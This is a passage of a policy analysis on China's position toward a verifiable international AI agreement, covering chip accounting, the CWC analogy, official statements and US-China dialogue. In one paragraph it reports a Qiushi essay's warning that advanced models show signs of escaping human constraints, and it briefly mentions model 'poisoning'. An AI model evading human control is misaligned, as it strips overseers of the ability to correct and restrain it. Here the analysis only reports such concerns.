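China appears in this research mainly as a rival whose cooperation any agreement would need. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their draft agreement therefore puts the two countries in charge and lets each gather its own evidence about the other. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that about 1.1 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are Chinese-owned but not tied to a known company. Inspectors would have to account for these chips, though they aren't necessarily hidden.

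Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. China's experience with the CWC is only partly encouraging, because OPCW inspectors do not review MIIT's permit decisions or find out why officials failed to punish a company. An AI agreement could require each government to share its permits, refusals and penalties with the others, which would be a big change from China's secrecy about its export controls.

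### What China says about AI

The November 2025 white paper on arms control from China's State Council Information Office deals with AI mainly as a military technology. It says that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and that humans must keep control of weapons systems and take final responsibility for them. It also says that China is developing military AI to meet its defence needs. These positions leave China a lot of room to develop military AI, because the paper sets no limit on that development and does not define an arms race.

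The white paper calls for the UN to play a pivotal role in setting rules for AI, and rejects rules drawn up by exclusive groups of countries. It also calls for an international framework for military AI based on "broad consensus". It is more specific about weapons in space, citing a draft treaty that China and Russia first submitted in 2008.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said the country would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China does not yet have a national law specifically on AI.

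Some of what Wang described would suit an AI version of Decree 190. According to *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* (2026), a report in National Business Daily, the government will encourage companies to disclose risks and report safety incidents and vulnerabilities. The government will also review its rules periodically and change those that no longer fit. A compute threshold would need this kind of review. In the report, Wang did not mention permits for large training runs or limits on their size.

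Sina Finance (2026) reported that Wang also called for international cooperation on safety standards, risk warnings and vulnerability reports. China already helps set international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) says that 49 of the 78 concern particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and that China has worked with other countries on a guideline for risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models. This work gives Chinese officials useful experience of negotiating technical rules, but agreeing on a standard does not require them to open a data centre to foreigners.

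The Qiushi essay goes further, warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that AI could threaten human survival. It also says that global rules are slow, poorly coordinated and weakly carried out, partly because countries have no common basis for auditing algorithms or classifying risks. Its remedies are more cautious. It opposes imposing a single regulatory model and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

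A detailed treaty need not conflict with that position, since the CWC sets common duties but lets each country choose the legal form they take. Uniform limits on training would be harder to reconcile with it. The essay may also not represent a change of policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a commentary on the LessWrong forum, notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and that the essay does not call for slowing AI development.

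In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but the Chinese account gives no details of any.

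China has asked for decades for international verification of the biological weapons treaty. In these statements on AI, it does not ask for verification, or offer to declare data centres or let inspectors into them.
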